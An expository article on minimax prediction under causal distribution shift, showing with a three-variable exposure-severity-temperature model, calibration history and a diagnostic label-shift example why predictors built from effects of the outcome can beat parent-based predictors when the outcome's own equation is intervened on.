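# Worst-case prediction when the outcome or its effects are intervened on

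## Worst-case prediction and the assumption that the outcome is left alone

Worst-case prediction is the problem of choosing a rule for predicting an outcome when the distribution of the data may differ between fitting and use. An analyst might fit a rule that predicts an outcome Y from covariates X, then use it in another hospital, or in the same hospital three years later, where X and Y are related differently. Ordinary regression doesn't protect against this, because it minimises only the average error on the training distribution. In the worst-case approach, the analyst specifies the set of changes that might occur and picks the rule whose largest expected error over that set is smallest.

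How well worst-case prediction works depends on the set of test distributions considered. If the test distribution can be anything, no prediction rule is better than any other. Some methods therefore allow only distributions within a fixed distance of the training distribution. Others describe the changes causally, as interventions on part of the process that generates the data. In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) argue for the causal description because it can cover test distributions far from the training data by any of the usual distance measures and still allow one predictor to perform well on all of them.

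The best-known result of the causal approach is that a predictor using only the direct causes of Y has the same error however the covariates change, provided that the mechanism producing Y stays the same.

### From a regression equation to a causal model

Suppose X is standard normal and Y = X + noise, where the noise is also standard normal and independent of X. Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, warns that such an equation, as a statistical model, fixes the joint distribution of X and Y, while what happens when somebody manipulates X is a separate, causal assumption. The equation alone therefore doesn't imply that raising X by 5 would raise Y by 5. The same joint distribution also comes from X = Y/2 + noise, where the noise has variance 1/2 and is independent of Y, so no amount of observing X and Y can show which variable causes the other. Setting X to 5 would make Y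 average 5 if X causes Y, but would leave Y's average at 0 if Y causes X.

A structural causal model supplies the missing assumption. It has one equation per variable, which gives that variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. Each equation is an assignment, meaning that the right-hand side produces the left. The direct causes of Y are called its causal parents. A covariate that Y causes, directly or through other variables, is called an effect of the outcome, or an anticausal covariate. The model has no causal loops, and its noise terms are independent of one another, which amounts to assuming that no unobserved variable affects two of the observed ones.

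A small model with one cause and one effect is enough to show most of what can happen:

- X1 = N1
- Y = X1 + NY
- X2 = Y + N2

N1, NY and N2 are independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. X1 could be exposure to a virus, Y the severity of the infection and X2 body temperature, all on convenient scales. The noise variances add, so X1 has variance 1, Y has variance 2 and X2 has variance 3.

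### Four predictors and their undisturbed errors

With no information about a patient, always guessing the average, 0, gives a mean squared error of 2, the variance of Y. Knowing the patient's exposure reduces this error. The parent-based predictor is the training-time conditional mean of the outcome given only its causal parents, which in this model is X1. Its error is Y − X1 = NY, so its mean squared error is 1.

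Temperature helps predict Y even when exposure is known, because X2 = X1 + NY + N2 includes the noise NY, which cannot be predicted from X1. Given X1, the difference X2 − X1 = NY + N2 measures NY with added noise N2 of equal variance, so the best linear estimate of NY is half the difference. The resulting predictor of Y is X1 + (X2 − X1)/2, the average of X1 and X2. Its error is (NY − N2)/2, and its mean squared error is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. With normal noise, this average is the conditional mean of Y given both covariates, so no predictor computed from X1 and X2 has a lower mean squared error as long as the model stays the same.

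Now suppose that only the temperature is recorded. Y and X2 have covariance 2 and X2 has variance 3, so the regression of Y on X2 has slope 2/3. Its error is Y − (2/3)(Y + N2) = Y/3 − 2·N2/3, with mean square 2/9 + 4/9 = 2/3. The slope is below 1 because a high reading is partly noise, and the right amount of shrinkage depends on how much Y varied in the training data.

The inverted-effect predictor does not make that correction. It solves the equation for an effect to recover the outcome, ignoring how the outcome was distributed in training. Here it uses X2 as the prediction, so its error is −N2 and its mean squared error is 1, which is 1.5 times that of the regression on the same covariate.

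| Predictor of Y | Error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| X1 (parent-based) | NY | 1 |
| (X1 + X2)/2 | (NY − N2)/2 | 1/2 |
| (2/3)·X2 | Y/3 − 2·N2/3 | 2/3 |
| X2 (inverted-effect) | −N2 | 1 |

If the three equations hold in use exactly as they did in training, the average of X1 and X2 is the obvious choice on these figures, and the inverted-effect predictor looks pointless.

### Interventions and worst-case risk

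An intervention changes one or more of the equations and leaves the others as they were. For example, *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) holds a covariate X2 constant at zero, so "X2 = 0" replaces X2's previous equation. Milder interventions keep part of the old equation. *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response* (Du and Xiang, 2022) lists three: shifts of the mean, changes of the coefficients and changes of the noise variance. Each can happen to a covariate or to the outcome. In the three-variable model, the four kinds of intervention, including outright replacement, look as follows.

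| Kind of intervention | Applied to X2 | Applied to Y |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the mean by c | X2 = Y + N2 + c | Y = X1 + NY + c |
| Noise scaled by k (variance k²) | X2 = Y + k·N2 | Y = X1 + k·NY |
| New coefficient b | X2 = b·Y + N2 | Y = b·X1 + NY |
| Equation replaced | X2 = a | Y = a |

A thermometer that reads half a degree too high shifts X2, and a worn-out one whose readings scatter more changes its noise. A drug that dampens fever changes the coefficient. If a clerk enters the same temperature for every patient, that value replaces the equation for X2, and X2 no longer depends on Y. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, call this replacement a do-intervention, following Judea Pearl's notation, and allow the assigned value to be fixed or random. They class shifts and rescalings of the noise as "soft" interventions, which they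 think may be more realistic in some applications.

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) point out in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* that changing a variable's equation usually alters the distribution of its effects but never that of its parents. For example, a faulty thermometer doesn't affect exposure or severity, but a change in exposure changes both severity and temperature.

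An environment is a setting, such as a hospital or a county, whose data come from one version of the structural causal model. Given a set of allowed interventions, the worst-case risk of a predictor f is the largest expected loss over all the test distributions that those interventions produce. With squared loss,

worst-case risk of f = sup over interventions i of E_i[(Y − f(X))²],

where E_i is the average in the model after intervention i. The minimax predictor is the one with the smallest worst-case risk. If the set contains only the training distribution, the minimax predictor is the ordinary conditional mean, here the average of X1 and X2.

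A predictor is minimax only relative to a set of interventions. Christiansen and colleagues prove that a predictor that is minimax for one set can do worse than the function of the direct causes under an intervention outside that set. Assuming that changes will be small therefore improves predictions when they are, but can make predictions worse when the changes are large.

### The guarantee for the parent-based predictor

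Suppose the noise in Y's equation is additive and independent of Y's parents, and there are no hidden common causes. Then the squared error of the parent-based predictor equals the variance of that noise under every intervention on the covariates.

1. Y's equation has the form Y = g(parents) + NY, where NY has mean 0 and variance σ² and is independent of the parents.
2. In the training data, the conditional mean of Y given its parents is therefore g, so the parent-based predictor is g.
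3. An intervention on the covariates rewrites equations of covariates. At test time Y = g(parents) + NY still holds, with the same g and the same distribution of NY. *This is the step that needs Y's equation unchanged.*
4. The error is Y − g(parents) = NY, and its mean square is σ².

The parents cancel in the last line, so their distribution at test time does not matter. In the three-variable model, the error stays at 1 whether exposure doubles, disappears or becomes the same for everybody. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) states the guarantee in this form for a setting where people react to the predictor. Its example is an insurer who prices car policies on the number of safety features, which affects the chance of a claim, and on the colour of the car, which does not. Customers who learn the formula can lower their premium by choosing a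 different colour, without becoming any safer. If the insurer prices only on causes of claims, customers have to fit more safety features to get a lower premium.

A constant error is not yet an optimal one, since the average of X1 and X2 had an error of 1/2 in the undisturbed model. Why does it lose in the worst case? Christiansen and colleagues split the squared error of an arbitrary predictor h into three parts, and the split carries over directly:

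E_i[(Y − h)²] = E_i[(g − h)²] + σ² + 2·E_i[NY·(g − h)].

The middle term is the same under every intervention i, again because Y's equation does not change. The first term is never negative. Only the last term can bring the total below σ², and it does so when h contains information about NY. In this model, that information has to come from an effect of Y. For the average of X1 and X2, the three terms are 1/2, 1 and −1.

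If an intervention replaces the equation of X2 with noise independent of the rest of the model, then NY is independent of both covariates, the last term is zero for every h, and no predictor has an error below σ². The parent-based predictor has an error of exactly σ² under every allowed intervention, so it is minimax whenever the allowed set contains at least one intervention of this kind. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues had proved an optimality result by a similar construction. For each allowed test distribution, they construct another in which the remaining covariates are independent of Y and its parents, so a predictor gains nothing by using them. Their set of test distributions contains every distribution that keeps the distribution of Y given its parents fixed, up to a technical condition on densities.

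Interventions on X1 alone pose a smaller threat. They don't affect three of the four predictors, because the errors of X1, the average and the inverted-effect predictor contain no N1, as the first table shows. They do affect the regression on X2. If the mean of X1 moves by s, the squared error of that regression becomes 2/3 + s²/9, which is 4.67 for s = 6. The error grows because the slope of 2/3 pulls every prediction towards the old average severity, which is no longer right. For somebody who sees only the temperature, this is label shift, a change in the distribution of the outcome while the distribution of the covariates given the outcome stays fixed.

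The two background conditions also matter. The first is additive noise. Kühne and colleagues note that without it, the error of the parent-based predictor can vary with the distribution of the parents, even though the conditional distribution of Y given the parents is fixed. Suppose Y = X1 + X1·NY, so that the scatter grows with exposure. The parent-based predictor is still X1, but its squared error is the mean of X1², which is 1 in training and 10 after a shift of X1 by 3. If X1 can move without limit and X2 can lose its link to Y, every predictor has infinite worst-case risk, so the minimax criterion cannot distinguish between them.

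Hidden common causes invalidate the second step of the proof. Let an unobserved V with variance 1 enter both equations: X1 = V + N1 and Y = X1 + V + NY. Regression in the training data gives X1 a slope of 3/2, since X1 also serves as a proxy for V, and the squared error is 3/2. If an intervention then replaces X1 with independent noise of variance v, the error rises to 2 + v/4. A predictor with the causal slope of 1 would have an error of 2 before and after the intervention, but ordinary regression does not produce that slope.

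Rojas-Carulla and colleagues tested the contrast between causes and other correlates on yeast. Their data cover 6,170 genes in 160 unaltered samples and 1,479 samples that each lack one known gene. They predicted the activity of a target gene from ten preselected others, and each test sample lacked one of these predictor genes. In 39 problems the missing gene was a cause of the target, and a regression pooled over the training data still predicted well. In another 269 the missing gene correlated strongly with the target without being its cause. The pooled regression did worse on these, and guessing the target's average without covariates did comparatively well. These results match the theory's predictions, although the label "cause" follows a definition that Peters and colleagues proposed. Because the test samples lacked a predictor gene and not the target, the experiment doesn't show what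 happens when someone intervenes on the target.

### The excluded case

The literature explicitly excludes interventions on the outcome, Y. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues count the parents of Y as a safe set of covariates provided that no intervention acts on Y. Peters and colleagues allow other changes, even to which covariates cause which, but specify that "interventions on Y are not allowed". Their proof that the parents give an invariant prediction relies on this condition. Christiansen and colleagues likewise write that they "do not allow for direct interventions on Y".

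More recent work still assumes that the outcome, Y, is left alone. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) proves that its predictor transfers to a new environment in which only covariates have changed. Kühne and colleagues draw a causal graph with a node for the environment and assume that no arrow runs from that node to Y. The first numbered assumption in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026), called modularity, is that the function in Y's equation and the distribution of its noise are the same in every environment, while the parents of Y may change freely. Du and Xiang call the assumption that no one intervenes on Y the fundamental assumption of this line of research.

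Peters and colleagues think an analyst can often check the assumption that the outcome was left alone. In a gene-deletion experiment, for instance, the biologists know whether they deleted the target gene. But this depends on knowing how the data arose, which cannot be learned from the data alone. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that assuming the invariance they need holds in the test environment is a strong assumption, and that nobody can test it on the training data. A hospital that receives a predictor from elsewhere usually has no record of what has happened to the disease since the predictor was built.

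Peters and colleagues also sketch a way to allow for interventions on Y in a few of the training environments. If at most a known number of environments are affected, one can search for covariates that give an invariant prediction in all the others. This helps identify the parents of Y, but it does not help predict Y in an environment where Y's own equation has changed, because a predictor based on the parents is wrong there even if the parents are correctly identified.

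Some definitions are looser. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) restates one under which an intervention is valid if, given Y's parents, the mean of Y stays the same and its variance stays within a finite range. Y's noise may therefore grow or shrink. The parent-based predictor keeps its form, but its error is no longer constant. In the additive model, its worst-case risk is the largest noise variance allowed. The definition still excludes interventions that shift Y's mean given its parents or change the coefficient on X1.

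*Invariant Risk Minimization* explains that earlier work ruled out changes to Y's equation because arbitrary changes make prediction impossible. This is correct when only X1 is observed. If Y = X1 + NY + c at test time, the parent-based predictor has a squared error of 1 + c², and if c is unbounded, so is the error of every function of X1. Du and Xiang allow Y's coefficients and noise to change arbitrarily, and replace the ban with a weaker requirement, that Y have at least one child (a covariate it directly causes).

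## First case: the outcome's equation changes and its effects stay stable

Suppose a new variant of the virus raises the severity of every infection by the same amount a. In the three-variable model, the equation for severity becomes Y = X1 + NY + a. The equations for exposure and for temperature, X2 = Y + N2, don't change. The hospital keeps using predictors from before the variant, and its staff don't know a.

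Substituting the new equation gives the four errors:

- The error of X1 is NY + a, with mean square 1 + a².
- The error of the average of X1 and X2 is (NY + a − N2)/2, with mean square 1/2 + a²/4.
- The error of (2/3)·X2 is Y/3 − 2·N2/3. Severity now has mean a and variance 2, so the mean square is (2 + a²)/9 + 4/9 = 2/3 + a²/9.
- The error of X2 at face value is −N2, with mean square 1.

| Predictor of Y | a = 0 | a = 1 | a = 3 | a = 10 |
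|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 (parent-based) | 1 | 2 | 10 | 101 |
| (X1 + X2)/2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 25.5 |
| (2/3)·X2 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.67 | 11.78 |
| X2 (inverted-effect) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a = 3, the inverted-effect predictor is the best of the four, although it looked pointless in the undisturbed model. It beats the average once a exceeds √2, about 1.41, and the regression on X2 once a exceeds √3, about 1.73. The standard deviation of severity in training is also √2, so the shift doesn't have to be extreme.

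*Causality-oriented robustness* (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2023) gives an example where the parent-based guarantee fails. In the example, Y is 2X plus noise. Predicting Y with the causal coefficient of 2 gives a constant error when only X is disturbed, but when Y is disturbed too, the error grows with the strength of the disturbance.

Using a stable effect as a predictor alongside the parents reduces the error caused by changes in Y's equation but does not eliminate it. Kühne and colleagues prove that if Y's equation is fixed, adding the effects that nobody alters, together with the other causes of those effects, never does worse than using the parents alone. In the three-variable model, this method predicts Y with the average of X1 and X2, and the error still grows as a²/4.

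### Shifts that come from unrecorded causes

Y's equation can appear to change even when the biology is the same. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, simulate an outcome with two causes, Y = C1 + C2 + noise, where C1 is missing from the data and so becomes part of the noise. If the mean of C1 rises by δ, Y's equation in terms of C2 shifts by δ, although the full equation hasn't changed. With all variances equal to 1, the squared error of C2 as a predictor is 2 + δ², which is 18 at δ = 4, the largest shift in their simulation.

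Their data also contain a proxy for the missing cause, X = C1 − C2 + noise. X is a stable effect of C1 rather than of Y, but it can serve the same purpose. A regression on C2 and X from unshifted data gives (3·C2 + X)/2, with mean squared error 3/2 + δ²/4. Solving the proxy's equation for C1 gives the predictor 2·C2 + X. Its error is the difference of two noise terms, so its mean squared error is 2 at every δ.

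Zuo and Wang fitted their regressions to data that already included some shifts. Both regressions still got worse as C1 moved, and the one with the proxy had the lower error as long as the proxy stayed reliable. They offer this as one reason predictors restricted to causal covariates often do no better in practice than ordinary regression on all covariates. A hospital rarely records every cause of a disease, so shifts of this kind are probably common.

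### Why the inverted effect is minimax

The argument for X2 resembles the one for the parents, but uses the equation X2 = Y + N2. This equation still holds at test time, so Y − X2 = −N2 however Y was produced, and the squared error is 1 for every a.

We still need to show that no other function f of X1 and X2 has a smaller worst-case risk. Let the noise be normal, and let a take any value.

1. The worst-case risk of f is at least its average risk when a is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance A², because a maximum is never below an average.
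2. With a drawn in this way, Y given X1 is normal with mean X1 and variance 1 + A². X2 then measures Y with noise of variance 1. Reciprocals of variances add when one combines normal information, so the variance of Y given both covariates is 1/(1/(1 + A²) + 1) = (1 + A²)/(2 + A²).
3. No function of X1 and X2 has a mean squared error below this variance, so the worst-case risk of f is at least (1 + A²)/(2 + A²).
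4. This holds for every A, and the bound approaches 1 as A grows. The worst-case risk of f is therefore at least 1.

X2 attains 1, so it is minimax. Since Y = X2 − N2, predicting Y from the two covariates amounts to guessing N2. In the training data, a temperature that is high for the patient's exposure is partly due to N2, and the average of X1 and X2 corrects for that. If severity could have shifted by any amount, a high temperature gives almost no information about N2, and the best guess for N2 is 0.

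The proof assumes that the analyst chooses f before seeing any data from the test environment. An analyst who first collects a batch of test inputs can do better, because the average of X2 − X1 over the batch estimates a.

### Shifts of limited size

Protection against every conceivable shift costs accuracy when the shift is small. Suppose instead that a may be random, is independent of the noise, and has a mean square of at most A². Consider the predictors (1 − w)·X1 + w·X2, where w is the weight on temperature. Their error is

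(1 − w)·(NY + a) − w·N2,

so their worst-case risk is (1 − w)²·(1 + A²) + w². Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = (1 + A²)/(2 + A²),

and the risk at this weight is also (1 + A²)/(2 + A²). The two expressions coincide only because N2 has variance 1.

| Largest root-mean-square shift A | Weight on X2 | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
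| No limit | 1 | 1 |

Nonlinear predictors cannot improve on this. If a is normal with variance A², which the assumptions allow, the conditional mean of Y given both covariates is the weighted average above, and step 2 of the proof gives the same risk. The normal shift is the least favourable, meaning it makes the smallest achievable error as large as possible. Knowing that the shift has this distribution would not help the analyst lower the worst case.

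If a is instead a fixed number between −A and A, the formula still gives the best linear rule and an upper bound on the minimax risk. A nonlinear rule can then do somewhat better because the shift, unlike a normal one, never exceeds A in absolute value.

With the shift limited to A = 3, the predictor puts weight 10/11 on temperature (X2). Its error is 0.83 if there is no shift, compared with 0.5 for the average of X1 and X2. The predictor's error rises to 0.91 if the shift is 3 and 1.66 if it is 10. Using X2 alone as the prediction gives an error of 1 in all three cases, so assuming a limit on the shift reduces the error very little here unless A is small.

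### Four ways to change the outcome's equation

The table compares a shift with the other three interventions on Y. "Best function of X1" is the function an analyst would choose if they knew the change fully but had only exposure available.

| Change to Y | X1 | (X1 + X2)/2 | (2/3)·X2 | X2 | Best function of X1, and its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 3 | 10 | 2.75 | 1.67 | 1 | X1 + 3, error 1 |
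| Noise scaled by 3 | 9 | 2.5 | 1.56 | 1 | X1, error 9 |
| Coefficient −1 instead of 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1 | −X1, error 1 |
| Y = 3 for everybody | 10 | 2.75 | 1.44 | 1 | 3, error 0 |

Scaling the noise by k leaves the parent-based rule correct but changes its error to k². In *An Invariant Matching Property for Distribution Generalization under Intervened Response*, Du and Xiang (2022) let Y's coefficients change but keep its noise fixed. They describe changes in the noise variance as a challenging case, because this variance is the smallest error achievable when predicting Y from its parents.

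After a shift or a new coefficient, exposure is as informative as before, but the parent-based rule predicts the wrong severity from it. With the coefficient at −1, exposure protects against severe infection, but the old rule still predicts the worst outcomes for the most exposed. The regression on X2 happens to keep its training error of 0.67 in this example, because severity has the same mean and variance as in training.

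If an intervention replaces Y's equation so that Y no longer depends on its direct cause, exposure (X1), then X1 carries no information about Y. The parent-based predictor then only adds the scatter of X1 to the prediction. When Y = a, its error is a² + 1, which is worse than the error of a² from always guessing 0.

The error of X2 is 1 in every row because none of these changes alters the equation for temperature. X2 is also minimax for each kind of change when the size of the change is unlimited. For the noise, this follows from the proof above, because adding a normal shift of variance A² to normal noise is the same as scaling that noise by √(1 + A²). For a new coefficient or a replacement, the same four steps apply if the coefficient or the assigned value is drawn from a very wide normal distribution.

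The guarantee for X2 lapses if the thermometer changes together with severity.

### Several stable effects

Suppose the clinic also records the pulse, X3 = Y + N3, where N3 is independent of the other noise and has variance 4. The error of a linear predictor with weights w2 on temperature and w3 on pulse contains the term (1 − w2 − w3)·Y. If severity can shift without limit, the error is bounded only when the two weights add up to 1. Exposure then gets no weight, since it could only add variance.

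The remaining error is −w2·N2 − w3·N3, with mean square w2² + 4·w3². Under the constraint, the mean square is smallest at w2 = 4/5 and w3 = 1/5, where it equals 0.8. Equal weights would give 1.25, which is worse than using the thermometer alone. The proof for a single effect extends to this case because the reciprocals of the noise variances sum to 1 + 1/4 = 1.25, and 1/1.25 = 0.8. No nonlinear rule has a smaller worst-case error.

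This is generalised least squares, the standard method for combining measurements of unequal or correlated accuracy. Write the effects as a vector X = γY + N, where γ holds their coefficients and Σ is the covariance matrix of their noise. The predictor and its worst-case error are

γᵀΣ⁻¹X / (γᵀΣ⁻¹γ) and 1/(γᵀΣ⁻¹γ).

The formula also shows which effects are redundant. If a nurse copies the temperature, X2, onto a chart and sometimes makes a mistake, the chart entry is X2 plus further noise. The entry is an effect of severity, but generalised least squares gives it a weight of exactly 0, and the error stays at 1.

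The outcome's parents can still be useful if they also enter the equation of one of its effects. Du and Xiang give an example in which, with the variables renamed, Y = b·P + Q + noise and R = Y + P + noise, and the coefficient b changes between environments. R − P recovers Y with an error of 1 whatever b is, while R alone would mix Y with P. The analyst therefore needs P to interpret R correctly, even though P no longer predicts Y in a known way. If b were known, the conditional mean of Y given P, Q and R would have an error of 1/2.

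### Weak effects and effects that cannot be inverted

Du and Xiang require Y to have a child, but that child can still be nearly useless for predicting Y. Suppose temperature responds only slightly to severity, so that X2 = 0.1·Y + N2, where N2 has variance 1. Solving for Y gives the predictor 10·X2, whose error is −10·N2, with a mean square of 100. In general, an effect with coefficient γ and the same noise variance gives a mean squared error of 1/γ².

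The bound of 100 holds for every shift, and 10·X2 is still minimax if the shift is unlimited. But the parent-based predictor, with its error of 1 + a², is better for every shift smaller than about 9.95. If the root-mean-square shift is at most 3, the minimax predictor puts a weight of 0.09 on 10·X2 and the rest on X1, and its worst-case risk is 9.09, compared with 10 for exposure alone. The weak effect therefore helps very little against moderate shifts and becomes important only when shifts are very large.

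Some effects do not determine the outcome even without noise. For example, a meter may display the size of an electric current but not its direction. Let X2 = Y² + N2 and suppose an intervention sets Y to either t or −t. The two covariates have the same joint distribution in both cases, so a predictor's output p also has the same distribution in both. The squared errors (t − p)² and (t + p)² average t² + p², which is at least t². Since t can be arbitrarily large, every predictor has infinite worst-case risk.

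In the training data, the exposure X1 usually indicates the sign of Y, because Y = X1 + NY tends to be positive when X1 is. An intervention that replaces Y's equation removes that information. If Y can only be positive, its sign is already known and one can take the square root.

For outcomes with a finite number of classes, the corresponding condition is on a matrix. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, estimate the class probabilities in a new environment from the average of a stable effect there. Suppose there are two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p, and the effect has mean g1 in class 1 and g2 in class 2, given the other covariates. The average of the effect is then g1·p + g2·(1 − p), which can be solved for p if and only if g1 and g2 differ.

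With three classes, Goddard and Xiang need two stable effects and an invertible 3×3 matrix. The first two rows of the matrix contain the class means of the two effects, and the last row consists of ones because the class probabilities sum to 1. They expect the matrix to be invertible in generic cases. An effect with mean Y² shows how invertibility can fail. If Y is −1, 0 or 1, the effect has means 1, 0 and 1, so its mean cannot distinguish −1 from 1, however much data there are. Adding a second effect with mean Y makes the matrix invertible.

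### The calibration debate

Statisticians have argued about the choice between X2 and (2/3)·X2 for measuring instruments since the 1960s. Parker, Vining and colleagues, in *The Prediction Properties of Inverse and Reverse Regression*, describe a NASA test aircraft with sensors on its control surfaces. To calibrate the sensors, engineers set a surface to precisely known angles in the laboratory and record the electrical signal. In flight, they see only the signal and have to infer the angle. The angle is the outcome, and the signal is its effect. Engineers choose the angles in the laboratory, but the pilot's commands determine them in flight, so the outcome's equation changes, as it nearly always does in calibration.

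The "classical" estimator fits a regression of the signal on the known angles and solves it for the angle:

estimated angle = (signal − estimated intercept)/estimated slope.

*A Dynamic Approach to Linear Statistical Calibration* (2014) traces the classical estimator, which is the inverted-effect predictor with estimated coefficients, to Eisenhart in 1939. In 1967 Krutchkoff proposed regressing the angles on the signals directly, which corresponds to (2/3)·X2. This became known as the "inverse" estimator, a misleading name because the method doesn't invert anything. Parker and colleagues instead use "inverse" for the classical estimator and "reverse" for Krutchkoff's.

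Krutchkoff compared the two by simulation and reported that his estimator had the smaller mean squared error throughout. According to Parker and colleagues, Berkson in 1969 and Halperin in 1970 disputed this, showing that in large samples Krutchkoff's estimator has the smaller error only when the true value is close to the average of the calibration values. *On the Choice of Regression in Linear Calibration* (1970) also limits his conclusion to small samples, and finds that the advantage shrinks with more than one reading of the unknown quantity.

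Both objections can be seen in the three-variable model. If severity is fixed at y, the predictor (2/3)·X2 has an error of y/3 − 2·N2/3, with mean square y²/9 + 4/9. This is below 1, the mean squared error of X2 itself, only when y is between −2.24 and 2.24. At y = 10 it is 11.6. If the nurse averages four independent readings, the mean squared error of the average is 1/4, and (2/3) times the average has a smaller error only when y is between −1.12 and 1.12. More readings reduce the noise but not the bias of y/3 that comes from shrinking towards the training average.

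More training data doesn't remove this bias either. According to the approximate formulas of Parker and colleagues, repeating the calibration measurements reduces the bias of the classical estimator but not the bias of Krutchkoff's estimator. With a good instrument, the bias is too small to matter in practice. If the noise is 1% of the largest calibration value and half the measurements lie at each end of the range, Krutchkoff's estimator is off by about one part in 10,000.

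A more awkward objection is that the classical estimator divides by the estimated slope, which can come arbitrarily close to zero when the noise is normal. *A Statistical Perspective on Inverse and Inverse Regression Problems* (2017) explains that the estimator's mean squared error is therefore infinite, which led Krutchkoff to look for an alternative. Williams replied in 1969 that if the sign of the slope is known and the noise is equally large in calibration and in use, the only unbiased estimator has infinite variance. He took this as a reason to report confidence limits instead of a single estimate. The minimax result for X2 avoids the problem only by assuming that the effect's coefficient is known.

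Parker and colleagues think the infinity has no practical importance. With noise of 1% and a slope of 1, they estimate that a slope of zero is a hundred standard deviations away. Their simulations support this view for precise instruments. In one design, they measured −1, 0 and 1 twice each. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the 95% prediction intervals at the ends of the range averaged about 0.62 wide for both methods. At 0.5, the classical intervals averaged about 6.5 and Krutchkoff's about 2.9, although both contained the true value roughly 95% of the time. But every value they tried to recover lay between −1 and 1, inside the range of the calibration data, where shrinkage does the least harm.

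Weak effects cause the same trouble in confidence sets. *A Statistical Perspective* gives Hoadley's 1970 formula, in which the set depends on a test of whether the slope is zero. If the slope is clearly different from zero, the set is an ordinary interval. Otherwise it can be two half-lines or the whole line. For a slope of 0.1, noise of variance 1 and 100 calibration values of variance 1, the test statistic is 1 if the estimates are exactly right, below the 5% threshold of about 3.9. The 95% confidence set is then the whole line unless the estimated value is very large.

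Hoadley also justified Krutchkoff's estimator by showing that, for a single new reading, it is the posterior mean under a particular prior distribution for the unknown value. In large samples, this prior has roughly the same mean and variance as the calibration values. Krutchkoff's estimator is therefore a sensible choice when new values resemble the calibration values. Hoadley's prior makes this assumption explicit, and the classical estimator doesn't need it.

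Fox (1991) considered the early controversy largely resolved, but Jensen and Ramirez (2013) still called it long-standing and unresolved. More simulations were unlikely to settle it, because the result depends on how far the new values lie from the calibration average, and whoever runs the simulation chooses that distance.

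## Second case: diagnosis from symptoms when the disease becomes more or less common

In the first case, severity was a number that could rise without limit. Many medical outcomes are instead yes or no, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. An intervention on such an outcome can only change its prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, which lies between 0 and 100%. Every classifier therefore has a finite worst-case error, and an analyst can weigh that error against the accuracy lost if prevalence doesn't change.

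Disease prevalence changes often, for reasons that include seasons, public health measures, demographic change and new clinical practices (*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, 2025). Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a hospital that trains a pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the classifier suddenly flags 5% of patients. Because it was trained when pneumonia was very rare, it probably misses doubtful cases, so the true prevalence may be higher than 5%.

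### Why intervening on the disease is label shift

Suppose that every covariate is an effect of the disease and that no hidden variable affects both. The joint distribution of disease Y and symptoms X then factors along the causal direction:

p(x, y) = p(y)·p(x | y).

The equation for Y produces p(y), and the equations for the symptoms produce p(x | y). An intervention on Y therefore changes p(y) but not p(x | y), a change called label shift.

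*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of handwritten digits. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention causes the image. If people start writing 7s more often, their 7s still look the same as before.

The change can start in Y's own equation or in a cause of Y, as when exposure rises and the hospital records only temperature. Either way, it appears in the data as a change in p(y), as with a cold winter, a vaccination campaign or a new variant. Recruiting a fixed number of sick and healthy people for a study also changes p(y). Admitting people to a clinic because of their symptoms is different, because it changes how symptoms are distributed among the sick.

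A classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of disease given the symptoms, which changes when the disease becomes more or less common. During a pneumonia epidemic, a patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia than before, even though pneumonia still causes the same cough.

### One test at two prevalences

Let a test score be normal with variance 1, with mean 0 in healthy people and mean 2 in sick people. At prevalence q, the classifier with the fewest errors flags a patient when q times the sick density exceeds 1 − q times the healthy density. Taking logarithms gives the threshold

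t = 1 + ½·ln((1 − q)/q).

At 10% prevalence the threshold is 2.10, slightly above the average score of the sick. The classifier misses 54% of sick patients and flags 1.8% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 people, that makes 54 missed cases and 16 false alarms, an error rate of 7%.

If prevalence rises to 90% and the hospital keeps the threshold of 2.10, the classifier still misses 54% of the sick, but its error rate is now 49% because most people are sick. A classifier refitted to the new prevalence would have a threshold of −0.10 and an error rate of 7%.

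| Prevalence | Threshold 2.10 (fitted at 10%) | Threshold 1 | Best threshold for this prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0% | 15.9% | 7.0% |
| 30% | 17.4% | 15.9% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 27.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 90% | 48.7% | 15.9% | 7.0% |

With a threshold of 1 the error rate is the same in every row. This is the minimax classifier.

### Why equal error rates are optimal

Let m be the share of sick patients whom a classifier misses and f the share of healthy people whom it flags. Label shift leaves both unchanged, because the scores within each group keep their distribution. The error rate at prevalence q is therefore

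q·m + (1 − q)·f,

which is a straight line in q. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift*, use the same linearity for any number of classes. A straight line is highest at one of its ends, so the worst-case error over all prevalences is the larger of m and f.

1. At a prevalence of 50% the error rate is (m + f)/2, which can't exceed the larger of m and f.
2. The best threshold at 50% is 1, with an error rate of 15.9%. No other rule based on the score does better at that prevalence.
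3. The worst-case error of every classifier is therefore at least 15.9%.
4. With a threshold of 1, m and f are both 15.9%, so this classifier attains the bound.

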